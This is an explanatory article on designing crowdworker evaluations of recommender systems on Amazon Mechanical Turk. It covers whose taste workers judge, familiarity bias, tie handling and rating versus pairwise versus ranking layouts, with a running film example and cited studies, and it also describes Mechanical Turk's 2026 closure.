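# Evaluating AI recommendations with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers: task design, blinding and reliability

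## What a crowdworker evaluation of recommendations is

In a crowdworker evaluation of recommendations, researchers recruit people, called workers, through an online marketplace and pay them a small sum per task to judge a recommender system's suggestions. A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a user from a large collection, such as films to watch, books to buy or people to follow. Some systems produce a list of suggestions, and others predict how much the user would like each item. For two decades researchers usually found workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. They used workers because the usual way of scoring recommender systems, which needs no judges, has a weakness that more data of the same kind does not fix.

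### Scoring against a hidden choice

The usual way to evaluate a recommendation system starts from a log of what people did. The researcher hides some of the recorded choices, gives the system the rest, and checks whether it recovers the hidden ones, which serve as the ground truth. Shani and Gunawardana describe this procedure in *Evaluating Recommendation Systems*, a survey of the field's methods. A hidden choice records one action by a real user, but it does not prove that the user had no better option.

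Ana, an invented viewer on an invented film service, watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *The Thing*, and then *Jurassic Park*. A researcher hides *Jurassic Park* and asks two systems to recommend five films each. The older system, the baseline, recommends the service's most-watched films: *Titanic*, *Jurassic Park*, *The Lion King*, *Forrest Gump* and *Toy Story*. The new model bases its recommendations on Ana's history: *Moon*, *The Fly*, *Annihilation*, *Solaris* and *Event Horizon*.

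A common score for such lists is recall at k, the share of the user's hidden choices that turn up among the first k suggestions:

recall at k = (hidden choices among the first k suggestions) ÷ (all hidden choices)

Ana's one hidden choice, *Jurassic Park*, is second in the baseline's list, so the baseline's recall at 5 is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, though its recall at 1 is 0. The model's list does not contain the film, so its recall at 5 is 0. The researcher repeats this for thousands of users and averages the results. With one hidden film per user, an average recall at 5 of 0.18 means that the system put the hidden film in its top five for 18% of users.

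Suppose the log covers one more month, in which Ana watched *Moon*. The researcher now hides both films, and each system recovers one of them and scores 0.5. The model has caught up with the other system, even though neither list has changed.

Shani and Gunawardana would ideally replay the log in order of time, so that the system predicts each choice before learning what it was. This takes a lot of computing. Researchers can reduce it by picking one moment and hiding every choice after it, or reduce it further by ignoring time and hiding choices at random, which assumes that the order of a person's choices does not matter. Many papers fix the number of known or hidden items per user. Shani and Gunawardana consider this useful for diagnosing an algorithm but unreliable for predicting how it will perform on a real site, where the number of ratings varies between users.

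### Offline scores, user studies and live tests

All of this is offline evaluation, in which nobody uses the system while the researcher scores it. It is cheap and lets a team compare many candidate algorithms, but it assumes that people would behave with the new system much as they did before it existed. Shani and Gunawardana therefore limit offline scores to weeding out poor candidates before more expensive tests.

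The user study is one of those costlier tests. The researcher recruits a small group, has them carry out tasks with the system, and records what they do and what they say about it. In Shani and Gunawardana's example, people read news stories, sometimes with related stories suggested alongside and sometimes without. The researcher notes which suggestions they click, may track their eyes, and asks whether the suggestions were relevant. User studies answer a wider range of questions than any other method. But subjects must be paid or volunteer their time, so the groups are small and do few tasks.

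The other is the live test, or online experiment, in which a working site gives the new system to some of its real users, who typically do not know about the test. Shani and Gunawardana call it perhaps the most trustworthy of the three, though it yields only certain kinds of data. It also requires a site with users, which most academic researchers do not have.

Ana's case shows a flaw in offline scoring. She might love *Moon*, but if she never came across it, the log contains no sign of that, and recommending it counts as a miss, just as a bad recommendation would. This penalizes a system most when its recommendations differ from what users were being steered toward when the log was made. A baseline that recommends popular films is penalized much less, because those are the films people had the chance to choose.

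A live test would settle whether Ana watches *Moon* when somebody offers it to her. But the numbers a site collects can still mislead, as Chen (2014) argued in *Moving Beyond CTR* (CTR is click-through rate, the share of people shown a link who click it). In his example, if a bookshop replaces its suggestions with pornography, clicks will probably rise sharply. If it suggests shinier, more expensive books, revenue may rise for a while, until customers decide that the shop is expensive. Neither clicks nor revenue measures whether the suggested books are related to the book on the page.

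Chen's remedy was to have a couple of hundred workers on his own crowdsourcing platform each pick a book they had enjoyed in the past year, look it up on Amazon and rate the first three related books by other authors. Of the workers, 47% said they would definitely buy the first suggestion, 29% said they might, and 24% disliked it. Across the first three, workers rated 68% of Amazon's suggestions positively and 58% of Barnes & Noble's. They rated 51% of the Google Play Store's suggestions as terrible.

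The percentages reflect what workers said about buying, not actual purchases, so they should not be read as sales forecasts. The workers' reasons may be more useful. One worker noticed that two of three suggestions came from the middle of a series. Clicks would not reveal this fault, because the panel of suggestions did not mention the series. When Chen asked workers to sort the Play Store's failures, they found that 32% had no suggestion at all and that in 14% the book was in another language. He also valued the speed, since workers could judge a change in a couple of hours, while a live test might take weeks.

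### What the worker sees

A worker who judges recommendations may be looking at output from any of three sources, which researchers call conditions: the ground truth, the baseline and the model. Suppose that the researcher shows one film from each. The worker reads that a viewer has watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *The Thing*, and then sees

- *Jurassic Park*, which Ana in fact watched next (ground truth);
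- *Titanic*, the first film on the older system's list (baseline);
- *Moon*, the first film on the new system's list (model).

The worker might rate each film, pick the best, or put them in order. Many workers do this for many viewers, and the researcher tallies the results for each condition.

Which conditions to include depends on the question. Comparing *Moon* with *Titanic* tests whether the new system improves on the old one, which a team needs to know when deciding whether to replace it. Comparing *Moon* with *Jurassic Park* tests whether workers find the model's suggestion as fitting as the film Ana chose herself. The second test may be harder to pass, depending on how good Ana's choice was that evening.

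This is more limited than the user study Shani and Gunawardana describe, in which subjects use the system and the researcher observes how the suggestions affect them. The worker in Ana's case reads three titles and a line of history without using the system. But the researcher can cover hundreds of viewers for the price of a few laboratory sessions, and can ask about *Moon* directly, which is not possible with the log. Chen's study falls between the two, since its workers judged suggestions for books they had read themselves.

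### How Mechanical Turk worked

Mechanical Turk was a marketplace for small jobs that people did better than computers. It was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a chess master hidden inside. Requesters posted the jobs and workers did them. Each job was called a human intelligence task, or HIT, and was a self-contained task that a person could finish in a web browser, such as naming the colour of a car in a photograph. Judging Ana's three films would make one HIT.

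Amazon's *FAQs* describe how workers used the site. Workers signed in, saw the HITs open to them and accepted one, which started a timer. If the time ran out, the HIT became available to other workers. After a worker submitted an answer, the site offered a similar HIT, so one person could easily work through dozens of cases like Ana's in one sitting. The requester then had 30 days to approve the work, which released the payment, or to reject it. Amazon took no part in that decision, and a worker who disagreed could only write to the requester.

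A requester could have several workers do the same HIT, and each worker's copy was called an assignment. Amazon recommended this for checking quality and for subjective questions, such as whether *Moon* suits Ana. Outside Amazon, the terms were used more loosely. A Pew Research Center report (2016) described a survey for ten people as one HIT group containing ten HITs. In Amazon's documentation, this would be one HIT with ten assignments. So "500 HITs" in a paper may mean 500 cases or 500 judgements. With five workers per case, 500 cases would produce 2,500 judgements.

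The requester set the reward and, according to Amazon's *Pricing* page, paid a fee of 20% on top of it, plus a further 20% for any HIT with ten or more assignments. For 100 viewers and a reward of $0.20, nine workers per viewer would cost $216 ($180 in rewards and $36 in fees). Ten workers per viewer would cost $280 ($200 in rewards and $80 in fees), so requesters on a small budget had a reason to stop at nine.

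By default, any active worker could take a HIT. Requesters could restrict this by requiring qualifications, which were attributes attached to a worker's account. Amazon maintained qualifications for the number of approved HITs a worker had completed, the location in their registered address, and Masters status, which it awarded to workers with a strong record over thousands of HITs and charged requesters extra to use. Requesters could also write their own tests. A researcher using Ana's films, for example, might have admitted only workers who could tell *Solaris* from *Event Horizon*.

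A worker's approval rate was the percentage of their submitted assignments that requesters had approved. The example in Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* requires at least 95%. But according to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* page, the system gave any worker with fewer than 100 submitted assignments a rate of 100%, because a single rejection would otherwise distort it. A study that required only a 95% rate therefore let in complete beginners. Amazon advised adding a minimum number of approved HITs. Its two pages disagree on whose approvals counted. One refers to work done "for you", the individual requester, and the other to all the assignments a worker had submitted. The second reading is more likely, since the same page says Amazon drew these values from the whole marketplace.

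The rate also depended on how requesters behaved. Krista Pawloski, who started on the platform in 2008 and later organised workers there, wrote in the magazine In These Times, under the title *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, that requesters could deny that a job had been done and refuse payment without repercussions. Experiments on data quality can test how well such filters kept out careless answers.

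### The closure

At the beginning of July 2026, Amazon announced on the Mechanical Turk site that the service would take no new customers from 30 July. It assured existing users that the change would not affect them, but Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support*, already expected a full shutdown. News of the shutdown followed on 25 August. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, reports that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner on the site, that most of the workers she met heard about the shutdown from one another, and that Amazon's email arrived two days after the headlines. The email gave them about a month's notice.

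Amazon gave hardly any reason for closing Mechanical Turk. Its notice mentions regular reviews of its services and says, "Following an assessment, we've made the decision to close Amazon Mechanical Turk". Pawloski thought Amazon had been quietly withdrawing for years while Prolific, Appen, Mercor and others took over the work.

Mechanical Turk closed on the announced date. Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), updated in November, describe the marketplace as "permanently closed as of September 30, 2026", and Pawloski's article of 16 October refers to it in the past tense. Requesters could approve the last submissions and pay bonuses until 30 October. Their transaction history stays available until 28 January 2027, so researchers who still need to document their payments have until then to download it. The closure also removed the Mechanical Turk workforce from SageMaker Ground Truth, an Amazon data-labelling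 service whose name is unrelated to ground truth in Ana's sense.

Anyone can still recompute a result from the published studies and whatever judgements their authors released, but nobody can draw new workers from the same pool or describe that pool very well. The usual figure of more than 500,000 workers comes from Amazon's own documentation, as The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) observed, and Amazon did not disclose how many were still active at the end.

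Repeating a Mechanical Turk study on Prolific changes the workers, the entry requirements and the payment rules all at once. If Prolific workers prefer *Titanic* to *Moon* and Mechanical Turk workers did not, the original finding may have been fragile or the two crowds may differ, and the repeat alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Agreement is easier to interpret, because a preference found in both crowds is better supported than one found twice in the same crowd.

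Most of the design carries over to other platforms. A researcher still has to decide whose taste the worker should judge by, how to lay out the films on the screen, whether to reveal where each one came from, and how many people should judge each case. But a study that relied on Mechanical Turk's approval rate and Masters label for quality control needs a substitute on another platform.

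## Deciding whose preference the worker judges

A researcher who asks a worker to judge a recommendation, such as the film *Moon*, has to specify whose taste counts. Workers can judge recommendations made for themselves (a first-party judgement) or guess what somebody else would like (a third-party judgement). They can also ignore personal taste and judge whether a film plausibly fits a request or goes with another film. If a paper reports only that workers "preferred" the new model, readers can't tell which kind of judgement the workers made.

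### One list, three verdicts

Suppose a worker named Ben hates horror and reads the new model's list for Ana: *Moon*, *The Fly*, *Annihilation*, *Solaris* and *Event Horizon*. If the question is what he would watch, he rejects *The Fly* and *Event Horizon*. If the question is what Ana would watch, he probably accepts both, since she has seen *Alien* and *The Thing*. If the question is whether *The Fly* goes with *The Thing*, he can say yes without considering anyone's taste, because both are gory remakes of 1950s science fiction films.

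*Jurassic Park* is the opposite case. Ben may love it, and Ana watched it next, but a worker asked whether it fits with *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *The Thing* could reasonably say no.

A list can do well on one question and badly on another without any worker having made a mistake. The right question depends on what the site offers its users. If it puts a row called "more like this" under a film, users expect similar films, and asking workers how well the films fit tests that directly. If it offers Ana a page of personal picks, only her own taste matters, and Ben's opinion of horror is irrelevant.

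### What each question needs on screen

First-party judging takes the most preparation, because the researcher knows nothing about the worker's taste until the worker arrives. Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac, in *Item familiarity as a possible confounding factor in user-centric recommender systems evaluation*, ran a study of this kind on Mechanical Turk. Each participant first rated at least 15 films they had seen. The researchers added these ratings to 400,000 others from the film recommendation site MovieLens and recomputed the recommender while the participant waited. They were testing five recommenders of different speeds, so they delayed the faster ones to match the slowest, in case participants marked a recommender down for making them wait. The participant then rated ten recommended films one by one, with plot, cast and trailer available, said whether they already knew each one, and answered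 some questions about the list as a whole.

This design usually has no ground truth condition, because the researcher has a log containing the film Ana watched next but no log for Ben. At best, Ben can hold back a few films he has enjoyed, but he will recognise them when they appear.

When workers judge recommendations made for someone else, the study doesn't need a working system. The researcher can prepare the lists in advance, including those from the model, the baseline and the ground truth. The difficulty is showing workers what the other person likes. A list of titles shows what she watched but not whether she liked it. Star ratings convey more, though a worker can absorb only so many. In *A Crowd of Your Own*, Organisciak, Teevan and colleagues (2014) showed Mechanical Turk workers ten of a person's ratings because they expected twenty to be too many. The choice of examples also mattered.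 Ratings of two silver salt shakers give no hint that someone loves figurine ones. When the researchers sorted the items into taste groups and took one example from each, workers guessed much better than they did from randomly chosen examples.

Workers need the least information on screen when judging whether an item fits someone's list, provided they know the material. In *Recommendation as Generalization*, Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths (2020) gave Mechanical Turk workers between one and five items from a stranger's music playlist or reading list and asked what else belonged on it. Workers chose from a library that always included seven other items from the real list, seven of the same genre that were not on it, and seven from other genres. The same-genre items make the task harder, because a worker who picks everything in the genre gets seven right and seven wrong. The researchers first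 tested each worker's knowledge of the genres and used the results to decide which lists to show that worker.

Bourgin and colleagues then scored every recommender separately on how closely its picks matched the real playlist and how closely they matched the workers' picks. A recommender can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If an evaluation has only the workers' picks, a high score means that the system's picks fit people's idea of what goes together, which may differ from what the playlist's creator had in mind.

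### Guessing what a stranger likes

Most evaluations that use logged data ask for third-party judgements, so it matters how good people are at them. A rating has several ingredients, and a worker who has never met Ana can see only some of them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, write it as a sum:

rating = common appeal of the film + generosity of the rater + personal match + noise

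Common appeal is the part of a rating that all raters share. Generosity is how high a person tends to score everything. The personal match is how well the film suits that person beyond its common appeal. Noise comes from the person's mood and company that evening, and from stars being an imprecise measure of an experience. A worker who reads Ana's history can often judge common appeal, and can estimate her generosity if the screen shows her star ratings, but has to guess at the match. If the worker only ranks two films for her, her generosity doesn't affect the order, because it adds the same amount to both ratings.

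Workers can seem better at judging a person's taste than they are. Chen and colleagues took pairs of films that the same MovieLens member had rated differently and checked how often various predictors put them in the right order. The films' average ratings among all members, which carry no information about the individual, gave the right order 62% of the time. A worker who ignored the member's history and always picked the better-regarded film might do about as well, and the researcher would then be measuring the films' reputations instead of the member's taste.

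In *Who predicts better?*, Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues (2008) asked active MovieLens members to predict another member's ratings from that member's profile. MovieLens's own collaborative filter, which predicts a person's ratings from those of many other users, was more accurate on average. Some people beat it, and people did better than the program on some unusual or eclectic profiles. The participants were film enthusiasts, and a general pool of paid workers has no obvious advantage over them. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result for jokes, where a recommender's predictions were more accurate than even those of friends and family.

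This is a problem for using workers to judge between recommenders. If the model predicts Ana's ratings better than the average worker does, a worker who rejects *Solaris* on her behalf is often the one who is wrong. The exceptions with unusual profiles reduce the problem somewhat, since those are the users whose taste a program has the most trouble predicting.

Organisciak and colleagues measured the same skill on Mechanical Turk, using products and food instead of films. They collected photographs of salt and pepper shakers and of restaurant dishes in Boston and Seattle, and had 30 workers rate each set of 100 on a five-point scale according to their own taste. Some of these workers then served as "requesters", whose taste the researchers tried to predict. In taste-grokking, new workers saw ten of a requester's ratings and guessed the other 90, with a bonus for accuracy. In taste-matching,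 workers rated items for themselves, and the researchers used the ratings of whoever had agreed most closely with the requester on 20 sample items as predictions.

The researchers measured the typical error, in stars, as the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Lower values are better.

| How the researchers predicted the requester's ratings | Salt shakers | Boston food | Seattle food |
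|---|---|---|---|
| One random worker's own ratings | 1.64 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| Average of three random workers' own ratings | 1.51 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| One worker's guesses about the requester | 1.29 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Average of five random workers' guesses | 1.07 | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| Own ratings of the best match among ten workers | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Seeing the requester's ratings helped with salt shakers. One worker guessing the requester's preference was off by 1.29 stars, compared with 1.64 for a worker who gave their own. Averaging five workers' guesses reduced the error to 1.07.

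For food, by contrast, a single guesser did no better than a random worker who knew nothing about the requester. Organisciak and colleagues report that averaging five guessers cut the error by 9% for Boston and 19% for Seattle compared with one random worker. Compared with the average of three workers who rated the dishes for themselves, the error was the same for Boston (1.38) and barely lower for Seattle (1.28 against 1.30). The improvement seems to have come from averaging, with the ten example ratings contributing almost nothing. The comparison is rough, because the guessers worked on only four requesters per task, while all 30 workers served as requesters in the matching method.

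The workers' explanations suggest why the two domains differ. For salt shakers, they mostly mentioned visual style, which anybody can see in a photograph. Taste in food depends on things a photograph does not show. In the researchers' example, a guesser may not suspect that people who like beer also tend to like shawarma. Taste in films probably depends on both kinds of thing. A worker could easily spot Ana's liking for bleak science fiction from three titles, but not her reasons for avoiding a particular director.

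For food, using the ratings of somebody with similar taste worked better than asking workers to guess. The best match among ten workers was off by 1.08 stars in both cities, well below any of the guessers' averages. A researcher could use this method for films by asking workers to rate some of the films that Ana has rated and then counting only the verdicts of those who agree with her. This wastes labour because the verdicts of nine in ten workers go unused for any one user, although their ratings can serve for another user whom they resemble. The method has to use the workers' own ratings, because resembling a user does not seem to help people guess that user's ratings. Organisciak and colleagues note that in the study by Krishnan and colleagues, better-matched people were no better at predicting a member's ratings.

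Harder tasks widen the gap between workers. Organisciak and colleagues also showed workers one film review that a requester had highlighted, then had them guess which passages of another review the requester would find useful and highlight those. The highlights were scored from 0 to 1 for overlap with the requester's own. A random person's highlights scored 0.32, the average guesser's scored 0.30, and those of the best guesser in a pool of five scored 0.52. The workers who did best on one text were not reliably the best on the next, so the researchers could not have picked them out in advance.

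When workers guess a requester's ratings, researchers can compare the guesses with the real ratings to learn who is paying attention. They can't do this when workers report their own taste. Workers also told Organisciak and colleagues more often that they enjoyed the guessing task, although some were distressed when the examples gave them too little information.

### Guessing what you will like yourself

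Chen and colleagues studied how well people forecast their own ratings. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the MovieLens homepage showed members a film title and asked whether they had seen it. Members who said no then entered the rating they expected to give it. Members left 98.8% of the three million prompts unanswered, but the researchers still collected 26,020 forecasts. In 551 cases, from 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day after the forecast. The researchers required the one-day gap because many quicker ratings came within half an hour of the forecast, too soon for anyone to have watched a feature film.

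They compared these 551 forecasts with MovieLens's own predictions for the same films and members, and with those of recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings.

| Predictor | Correlation with the later rating | Average miss, in stars | Pairs of one member's films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own forecast | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| MovieLens prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
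| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Combination of all machine forecasts | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |

Matrix factorisation describes each member and each film with a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists fit together. The item neighbourhood method predicts the rating from the member's ratings of similar films. The combination also uses facts such as a film's age and genres.

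Members were clearly better than every program at forecasting their own ratings. They were still better after Chen and colleagues subtracted the film's general appeal and the member's tendency to rate generously, which leaves noise and how well the film suits that member in particular. On that remainder, the members' forecasts correlated 0.63 with the outcome, compared with 0.47 for the best program. So people know something about their own reaction to a particular film that their recorded ratings do not contain. Krishnan's members lacked that kind of knowledge because they were guessing about somebody else.

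The last column complicates this, because a recommender mostly has to put films in order for one person. On that task the trained programs trailed the members by five to eight points, a gap not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 77 members had rated two films differently, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the members. For ratings that members entered three months or more after the forecast, the trained programs ordered the films better than the members had. MovieLens's live system, at 56%, was barely better than chance.

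The programs also predicted ratings of old and famous films about as well as members did. In 238 cases, a member said they had not seen a film that they had rated at least a month earlier, typically about four years earlier. The members' forecasts correlated 0.67 with the forgotten ratings, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for the programs.

Only 2% of the forecasts led to a rating, and people tend to watch what they expect to like, so the rated films are a biased sample. When Chen and colleagues reweighted them to resemble the unrated films, the members still did better than matrix factorisation (0.75 against 0.53). But MovieLens members rate films as a hobby, and a Mechanical Turk worker paid by the task may know less about cinema and care less about the answer.

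These results favour first-party judgement for testing whether somebody will like a film at all. They are less decisive for testing which of two good recommenders orders a user's films better, because a well-trained program may order them about as well as the user can. Asking workers how sure they are seems to add little, since members' stated certainty barely improved the forecasts and the surest members were somewhat too optimistic.

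### Why familiar films win

First-party judgement also has a weakness, because people rate films they already know more highly. A recommender can therefore win by suggesting films everybody has seen.

Jannach and colleagues found this in the Mechanical Turk study that began with 15 ratings. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five recommenders. After attention checks, 96 of the 175 participants remained, about 20 per recommender. One recommender, PopRank, returned the films with the most ratings in the data, so everyone assigned to it saw essentially the same blockbusters. The other four used the participant's own ratings.

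On a standard offline test with MovieLens data, the personalised recommenders beat PopRank, and a matrix factorisation method called Funk-SVD did slightly better than the rest. But participants gave PopRank the best score for how well the films matched their preferences. A method that also strongly favoured popular films came second, and Funk-SVD received middling scores. On average, participants found the connection between their own ratings and PopRank's suggestions "mostly obvious", although PopRank had not used their ratings.

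Participants already knew nearly all of the films that PopRank suggested. Funk-SVD tended to suggest obscure films. Funk-SVD's films had higher average ratings on MovieLens than PopRank's, but participants rated them lower. Across the study, participants rated unfamiliar films lower, even when they had a plot summary and a trailer available.

The researchers suggest that films people have not seen take more effort to judge, and that people resent the effort or rate cautiously. Another explanation is that people mostly watch films they expect to like. Chen and colleagues found that MovieLens members went on to rate 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars and 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. A study with 20 people per recommender cannot separate these explanations, and Jannach and colleagues call it preliminary.

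This helps the baseline in Ana's case. Almost any worker has seen *Titanic*, *The Lion King* and *Forrest Gump*, but few have seen *Solaris*. A first-party study could easily put the baseline ahead, even though it only recommended films the workers already knew.

Sinha and Swearingen, in *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends*, had already separated the two kinds of success. They asked 19 people, mostly Berkeley students, to judge suggestions from three websites and three of their own friends. They called a recommendation "useful" if it interested the person and they had not read or seen it, and "trust-generating" if they had already enjoyed it, which gave them no new idea but showed that the source understood them. Both kinds counted as "good". Friends did better than the websites on good recommendations (85% against 46%) and useful ones (67% against 33%). Yet 11 of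 the 19 people chose a website when asked which source had given the best set overall. Seven people mentioned that the websites suggested things they had never heard of.

Researchers can easily make the same distinction in a worker study by asking, for each film, whether the worker has seen it and, if not, whether they would like to. They can then count the films that each worker hasn't seen but would like to. Comparing average ratings for unseen films alone works less well, because a list of popular films includes very few that workers haven't seen.

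Familiarity matters differently in third-party judging, because if Ben has never heard of *Solaris*, he is guessing about both Ana and the film. Giving him a synopsis helps, and so does testing workers' film knowledge, as Bourgin and colleagues did with a genre test.

### Do users act on the same preferences?

The purpose of these judgements is to learn which recommendations people would choose and be happy with. There is little evidence that workers' judgements predict this, and most of it comes from MovieLens members, who are not paid workers.

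Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues (2014), in *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, asked users to compare lists from three common collaborative filters on novelty, diversity, accuracy, personalisation and satisfaction, and then to choose the recommender they would like to use in future. Satisfaction predicted that choice. Satisfaction rose with perceived diversity and fell with perceived novelty, which fits the familiarity effect that Jannach and colleagues saw on Mechanical Turk. But the choice was another answer in the same session, and someone who had just said they were more satisfied with a list would naturally pick it.

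In the field study *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues let existing MovieLens members switch the recommender used for their own accounts, and followed 3,005 of them between November 2014 and March 2015. A quarter switched at least once, and most of those tried a few options and then settled on one. They most often ended with matrix factorisation, closely followed by an item-based filter, and far less often with a baseline that used only average ratings. The researchers also measured the accuracy, diversity and popularity of each recommender's list for each user, but these measurements did not directly predict which recommender the user would keep.

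The MovieLens result and PopRank's win on Mechanical Turk come from studies too different to show that workers like popular lists in a test while users reject them in daily life. MovieLens members could read that the baseline was "non-personalized", so they may have disliked the label more than the films. The baseline was also not a list of the most popular films, and all the recommenders on the site gave popularity a small weight, because earlier evidence had shown that users were more satisfied that way. The preference for well-known films is therefore not only a result of paid testing.

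Chen and colleagues come closest to linking a stated preference with later behaviour for the same film. MovieLens members were 17 times as likely to go on to rate a film they had expected to love as one they had expected to hate, so people's stated tastes do help predict what they will watch. But roughly nine in ten of the films they expected to love had no later rating when the data ended. MovieLens does not stream films, and some members may have watched these films without rating them. Even so, a worker's "I would watch this" is weak evidence that the worker will.

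*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a study outside recommendation, compared what language models treat as engaging with what users respond to. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked each by votes against other answers to the same question, because raw vote counts depend heavily on how many people saw the question. The more engaging the answers that language models were asked to write, the more explicit reasoning they added, while the answers users had voted up stood out more for emotion and vivid expression. A researcher who replaces workers with a language model should expect a similar gap between the model's judgments and users' preferences.

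The study provides less evidence about human judges. After the researchers trimmed over-explained passages from the AI-written answers, people preferred the trimmed answers to real ones in 67.4% of pairs. Nobody posted the trimmed answers on Quora or Reddit, so it is unknown whether they would have attracted more votes. Votes may not match judges' preferences, because users scrolling through a page may read neither answer, while judges have to read both.

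To test whether workers' judgments predict what real users do, a site could take recommendations it has already shown to users, have workers judge them for those same users, and check whether the films that workers favoured drew more clicks, viewings or purchases. Few such tests seem to have been published. The bookshop study in *Moving Beyond CTR* had no sales figures to compare with its workers' answers, and companies that hold both kinds of data have little reason to publish the comparison. Until somebody runs such a test, it is safest to treat a worker's verdict as evidence about the question the worker answered, whether that was "would you watch this?", "would Ana watch this?" or "does this go with *Alien*?"

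## Laying out the screen: ratings, pairs and rankings

After deciding whose taste counts, the researcher has to choose how workers will record their judgments. When judging recommendations for Ana, a worker could rate *Moon* from one to five, choose the better of *Moon* and *Titanic*, make the same choice with ties allowed, or rank several films. The format affects the study's cost, the mistakes workers tend to make, and sometimes which system wins.

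### One output on a scale

A rating directly measures how good a recommendation seems. If workers give the baseline an average of 1.5 out of 5 and the new model 1.9, the researcher learns that the new model is better but that both are poor.

Some workers are stricter than others. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) examined labels that judges had given to web pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. On a scale from 0 to 100, individual judges' typical scores ranged from 7 to 79. The middle half of the judges spread over 13 points, while two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most. These judges had read long guidelines, passed a test and earned an hourly wage, so a crowd paid by the task is unlikely to be more uniform.

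Suppose Ben gives *Moon* 3 and *Titanic* 2, while Carla, a more generous worker, gives them 5 and 4. Both prefer *Moon*. But if Ben rates only *Moon* and Carla rates only *Titanic*, *Titanic* scores higher, 4 to 3. Having every worker rate outputs from every condition avoids this problem, because each person's strictness then applies to all the conditions. Random assignment evens out strictness only on average. In the film study by Jannach and colleagues, each participant saw a single recommender, and with about 20 people per group, one group could easily have been more lenient by chance.

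The Bing judges' scores also varied by hour, running as much as 3.8 points below average at some hours, mostly late at night, and 2.7 points above it at others. If a researcher collected the baseline's ratings last year and adds the new model's ratings today, part of the difference may come from the workers or the timing rather than the models. Thomas and colleagues advise releasing the tasks for all systems at the same time.

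### Two outputs and a forced choice

The main attraction of a side-by-side comparison is that a worker's strictness doesn't affect it. Ben can say that *Moon* suits Ana better than *Titanic* without using a scale, just as Ana's generosity doesn't matter when her films are only put in order. Comparisons can also be quick. Zhu and Carterette (2010), in *An Analysis of Assessor Behavior in Crowdsourced Preference Judgments*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.13 to compare 17 pairs of search result pages and told them to expect five to seven minutes, or about 20 seconds a pair. The pages in each pair held the same ten results but placed the images differently. Judgements that need more reading take longer. In *The Role of Attributes in Product Quality Comparisons* by Moraes, Yang and colleagues, workers spent about 12 minutes on five pairs of products with descriptions, customer reviews and questions.

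Comparing two options does not show whether either one is good. If the old system recommends *Titanic* to everybody and the new one recommends *Toy Story* to everybody, the new one might win 90% of comparisons without using Ana's history. A researcher can add a rating to the same screen. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, a 2025 study of automatically written chart reports, annotators used sliders to compare two reports on qualities such as plausibility, then chose the better report overall. Sliders that only compare the two options would still not show whether either one is good, so at least one question should ask about each option separately.

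Zhu and Carterette describe another limitation, the "credit assignment problem". When two options differ in several ways, a preference does not show which difference caused it. They could partly work around this because they had varied the positions of two kinds of images independently. They found that some workers' preferences stayed fixed for one kind and shifted for the other during the session, while other workers' preferences shifted for both as they got used to the layouts. The cause is harder to isolate with two film lists that differ in genre, age and fame, and a short comment box may be the cheapest way to help identify it.

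Another typical problem with forced choice is that a worker who sees no difference between the options still has to pick one, and may click whichever button is nearest.

### Adding a tie

Zhu and Carterette let workers answer "no preference" and hid two pairs of identical pages among the 17 pairs to see who would use it. Eight of 33 workers claimed to prefer one of two identical pages. Zhu and Carterette rejected all eight as inattentive. Six of them also showed odd timing or rating patterns elsewhere, but the other two looked normal. Perhaps some workers assume that a requester who shows two things wants a winner. If so, the instructions should say plainly that a tie is acceptable.

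Researchers also have to choose how to count ties. If 100 workers compare *Moon* with *Titanic*, and 40 choose *Moon*, 30 choose *Titanic* and 30 call it a tie, *Moon* has a win rate of 57% if the researcher drops the ties, 55% if each film gets half of them, and 40% if only outright wins count. A paper that reports a win rate should therefore also give the number of wins, losses and ties. Splitting the tie button into "both good" and "both poor" shows whether workers who chose a tie liked both films or neither, which a simple comparison doesn't record.

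### Ranking three or more

With more than two systems, pairs multiply. Comparing k systems two at a time takes k(k−1)/2 comparisons per case, while a worker who ranks all k on one screen produces the same number of comparisons at once, as *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) points out. For four systems, 100 viewers like Ana and five workers per judgement, the totals are:

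| Format | Screens | Lists the workers read |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one list at a time | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comparing two lists at a time | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Ranking all four lists | 500 | 2,000 |

The saving is worth having only if a crowded screen does not slow workers down too much. Ou, Mayer and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, published in 2026). They gave each of 360 Prolific participants one of six formats. Half judged summaries of news articles and half judged colour adjustments to photographs, while software used their answers to propose better versions. Ranking several options took longer per screen than choosing between two, but for the summaries it took no longer per item. In both tasks, rating items one at a time took longer per item than rating several on the same screen.

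Every screen in the experiment had an "I don't know" option. In the summary task, participants who had to produce a strict ranking chose this option more often than those who could rank two summaries equally. Some of the participants giving strict rankings probably chose it because they had no other way to report a tie.

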